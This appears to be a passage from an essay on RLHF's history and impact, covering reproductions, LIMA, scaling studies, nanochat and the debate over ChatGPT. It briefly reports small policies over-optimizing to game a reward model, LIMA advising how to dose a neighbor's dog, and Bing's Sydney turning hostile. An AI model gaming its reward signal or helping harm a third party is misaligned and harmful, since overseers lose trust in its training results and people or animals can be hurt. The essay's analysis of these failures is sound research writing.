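OpenAI tried the method with the language models of 2017. Christiano (2023), the first author of the Atari paper, recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in the middle of that year. It used LSTMs, an older type of network than the transformers behind the GPT models, and it "didn't look promising enough to scale up". He had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, a schedule he now calls about 2.5 times too optimistic. This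 is the most direct early evidence that base models were the limit, but it comes from one unpublished prototype, and he doesn't explain what went wrong.

### One set of labels, three sizes of model

Hugging Face reproduced the Reddit work with Pythia models of three sizes, using the same OpenAI labels for each. At each size, the team fine-tuned the model on Reddit summaries, trained a reward model of the same size and ran PPO for a million attempts. It repeated the procedure with four random seeds. The table shows how often the reward models chose the same summary as OpenAI's labelers and as GPT-3.5, which also judged the final summaries.

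| Parameters | Agreement with labelers | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones in nearly 80% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. Models of the two larger sizes also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

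The smallest model was unreliable. Two of its runs over-optimized, reaching KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These policies ran words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". Even after the KL penalty, their reward was higher than in the other runs.

Measured against the human labels, the smallest reward model was only six points behind the largest, which is little sign of a size threshold. Its 40% agreement with GPT-3.5 is more worrying. A model that was merely weak would agree about half the time, so the lower figure suggests that this one had learned a systematic preference.

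These results show that larger models trained more dependably on the same labels. They can't show whether the policy or the reward model needed to be larger, because both grew together. The failures at 1 billion parameters may also be partly due to the learning rate, which OpenAI had tuned for each stage of training and Hugging Face kept the same throughout.

Hugging Face had several advantages over the 2019 team, including carefully collected labels, a cheap automatic judge and OpenAI's published code. Hugging Face lists more than 20 details of the procedure that can affect the results. For example, the reward model learns to score a summary only at the end-of-text marker, so its score is meaningless if the marker is missing. The fix is to give such summaries a fixed reward of −1. A team that didn't know this could get poor results and blame the base model.

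### One thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how much training a strong base model needs after pretraining. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 example answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from an existing dataset.

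Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. The table shows how often they rated LIMA's answer at least as good.

| Compared with | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

Teaching the model to hold a conversation took even fewer examples. In ten test conversations, the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when its training data contained no dialogues. After the team added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

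Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their results are good evidence that a strong base model already has the knowledge to give good answers, since 1,000 examples could hardly teach it the content of 300 unrelated replies.

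LIMA's results are weaker evidence that RLHF was unnecessary. LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different base models, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. A fairer test would train the same LLaMA model with and without human comparisons. OpenAI had run a similar test with GPT-3, and its labelers preferred the PPO model to the supervised one 73% of the time.

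LIMA was also not dependable enough for a product. It gave safe replies to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The team acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Such answers matter to a company with a million users, even if the average answer is excellent.

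By 2023 researchers also knew what a helpful assistant should sound like. Zhou and colleagues wrote their answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples didn't help. OpenAI may have needed far fewer than the 13,000 examples it used for InstructGPT, but at the time nobody could have known which thousand to keep.

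### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that larger models gained less from RLHF. They trained policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters on a mixture of general chat, mathematics and programming. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. If RLHF brings out what a base model has learned, larger models might have been expected to gain more.

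Larger policies may start with higher scores and have less room to improve. A reward model of fixed size is also weaker relative to a larger policy, and Hou and colleagues suspected errors in the reward model. A larger reward model helped somewhat on five tests, where the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 before PPO, 52.3 after training with a reward model of its own size, and 53.5 with the 32-billion-parameter one. But on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model gave better results, perhaps because the larger one had fitted more of the noise in people's choices.

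These results contradict the idea that RLHF keeps helping more as models get larger. RLHF may still need a sufficiently capable base model, because even the smallest policy tested was a modern model more than ten times the size of the GPT-2 used in 2019. The reasoning tests have right answers, so the results may not carry over to qualities such as tone.

More training prompts didn't make up the difference. With over 200,000 prompts, test results improved quickly and then leveled off, although the reward kept rising. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance, probably because good prompts are scarce. The InstructGPT team used about 31,000 prompts for PPO, and having more probably wouldn't have helped much.

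### A chatbot for $100

Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) applies later training methods to a weak base model. The program trains a small chatbot from scratch in about four hours, for roughly $100, on a rented machine with eight graphics processors. According to Willison (2025), the model has about 561 million parameters, fewer than the GPT-2 model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2019. After pretraining the model on web pages, the program trains it on 568,000 examples, most of them conversations, and then on another 21,400 in supervised fine-tuning.

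The model answers like an assistant but has very little knowledge. It scores 31.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. When Willison asked it about dogs, it described itself as a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than 1,000 of them. Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. A version with 1.9 billion parameters, trained for about $800, outperforms GPT-2 but falls "dramatically short" of models like GPT-5.

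This suggests that someone with later methods and data could have made a model of GPT-2's class hold a conversation, but few people would have found it useful. The comparison is imperfect, since *nanochat* doesn't use human comparisons, and a small model might still have done well at one narrow task. *nanochat* also uses conversation datasets and filtered educational web pages that didn't exist in 2019. The methods have kept improving, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a *nanochat* model of 1.4 billion parameters that takes about four hours on only four processors.

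### New abilities or existing ones

The *nanochat* program has an optional last stage of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes this stage as a simplified method without a reward model. In *nanochat*'s published results, the model solved 4.6% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 7.6% after reinforcement learning.

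After training, the model gave two thirds more correct answers, but it may not have gained a new ability. It had already solved about one problem in 22 before the training, which may only have made it succeed more often on problems it could sometimes solve.

One way to test how much depended on the base model is to see what a model can do with several attempts. Hou and colleagues found that using a reward model to pick the best of N answers improved scores considerably more than PPO with N answers per prompt. Better answers were therefore already among the model's samples, and reinforcement learning made only some of them typical. In WebGPT (2021), choosing among 64 answers also helped more than PPO.

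Research since LIMA supports the same conclusion about style, but the evidence on reasoning is less clear. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this work and concludes that much of the difference between base models and tuned ones is in a narrow set of stylistic words, which short prompts can also change. But its own results suggest that reasoning ability may be less superficial. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may well add abilities, though this would be little evidence about ChatGPT, whose training relied on people's preferences.

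The distinction between reweighting answers and learning new ones is partly a matter of degree. If training raises the frequency of a kind of answer from one in 100,000 attempts to 18%, this is still reweighting under the formula, but any user would say the model had learned to give it.

### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He published the post on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, in reply to people worried about the dangers of AI who thought his work had hastened them by making language models more profitable. He wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well, that cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

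His main critic in the comments was astonished, because ChatGPT had just become a huge success and the critic thought RLHF was roughly the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. The critic also argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, so it was far from certain that someone else would have done the work.

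Both points are too strong. ChatGPT also had a better base model than GPT-3, was trained on conversations, and was free to use on a website. DeepMind had trained Sparrow with human feedback, but Geoffrey Irving, who had ties to the original team, worked on it. Sparrow is therefore poor evidence that people with no connection to that team would have developed the method.

Christiano replied that reinforcement learning had made only a modest difference between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME, and text-davinci-003. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was trained to talk directly to its users, was easy to try, and reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also expected that John Schulman's team would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway.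 The critic doubted this, arguing that Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if persuaded that RLHF would speed up commercialization.

One user in the discussion had tested text-davinci-002 in dialogue and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT clearly better on its first day. Another, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. The large improvement came with a change of base model, so it can't be credited to fine-tuning alone.

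In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing. It became known as Sydney and often turned hostile. The critic cited another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and called the chatbot "economically unviable". If the guess was right, Sydney was a real example of a ChatGPT without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA didn't, although neither had used RLHF. It also read search results, which its users could manipulate. By contrast, a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* mentioned Character.AI's role-playing chatbots, which people liked and which the commenter thought might have been made without RLHF.

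Perhaps the most useful suggestion came from a commenter who guessed that RLHF does less to improve good answers than to prevent bad ones. LIMA fits this guess, because its answers were strong on average but included the advice about the dog. The guess would also explain how Christiano could see little difference in ordinary use while the critic saw a commercial necessity, since a company may have to withdraw a product because of its worst answers.

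Christiano had a reason to play down his own invention, because a smaller effect meant a smaller share of the blame. His remarks about base models are more persuasive because some of them weaken his case for having started early. He wrote that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were "way way weaker than GPT-3.5". He had also expected more advanced methods, such as having models debate each other or divide up a task, to start working with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but they needed models about 100 times as large. He considered this the best argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied methods that suited small models in the meantime.

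### What OpenAI could have built in 2020

By September 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, a well-run labeling team and a method that, as Christiano recalls, seemed ready for production. The company lacked instructions to train on, but labelers could have written them, as they later did for most of InstructGPT's supervised data.

Repeating InstructGPT's labeling at that time would have taken roughly 11,500 hours, if each of its 33,207 rankings and 12,725 example answers took 15 minutes. Forty people working 30 hours a week could have finished it in ten weeks. The largest PPO run, at 60 petaflop/s-days, would have taken about eight days on 256 graphics cards that each sustained 30 trillion operations a second. Hiring, failed runs and a second round of labels could easily have tripled the total time. Even so, OpenAI could probably have had a model like InstructGPT by the summer of 2021, about eight months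 before it published the paper.

This estimate is plausible because a first instruct model, trained with supervised fine-tuning, was on the API by January 2021. But it assumes that the researchers already knew what to do, whereas InstructGPT's team had to work out along the way how to limit the damage that PPO did to the model's other abilities.

Turning InstructGPT into a chatbot would have taken little extra data if GPT-3 had responded to training on dialogues as LLaMA did, though LLaMA had learned from several times as much text. The chatbot would still have been noticeably worse than ChatGPT. InstructGPT made up facts fairly often, and GPT-3 was worse at programming than GPT-3.5. GPT-3 could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so the chatbot would have lost the beginning of a long conversation.

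It is harder to judge whether the public would have wanted such a chatbot. Turley and Schulman had different views of how much worse ChatGPT could have been and still succeeded, and a 2021 version would have been more than slightly worse on facts. At 175 billion parameters, it would also have been expensive to offer for free. OpenAI could have offered the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT instead, but a model that small stores much less knowledge, and people asking it about many different subjects would soon have noticed.
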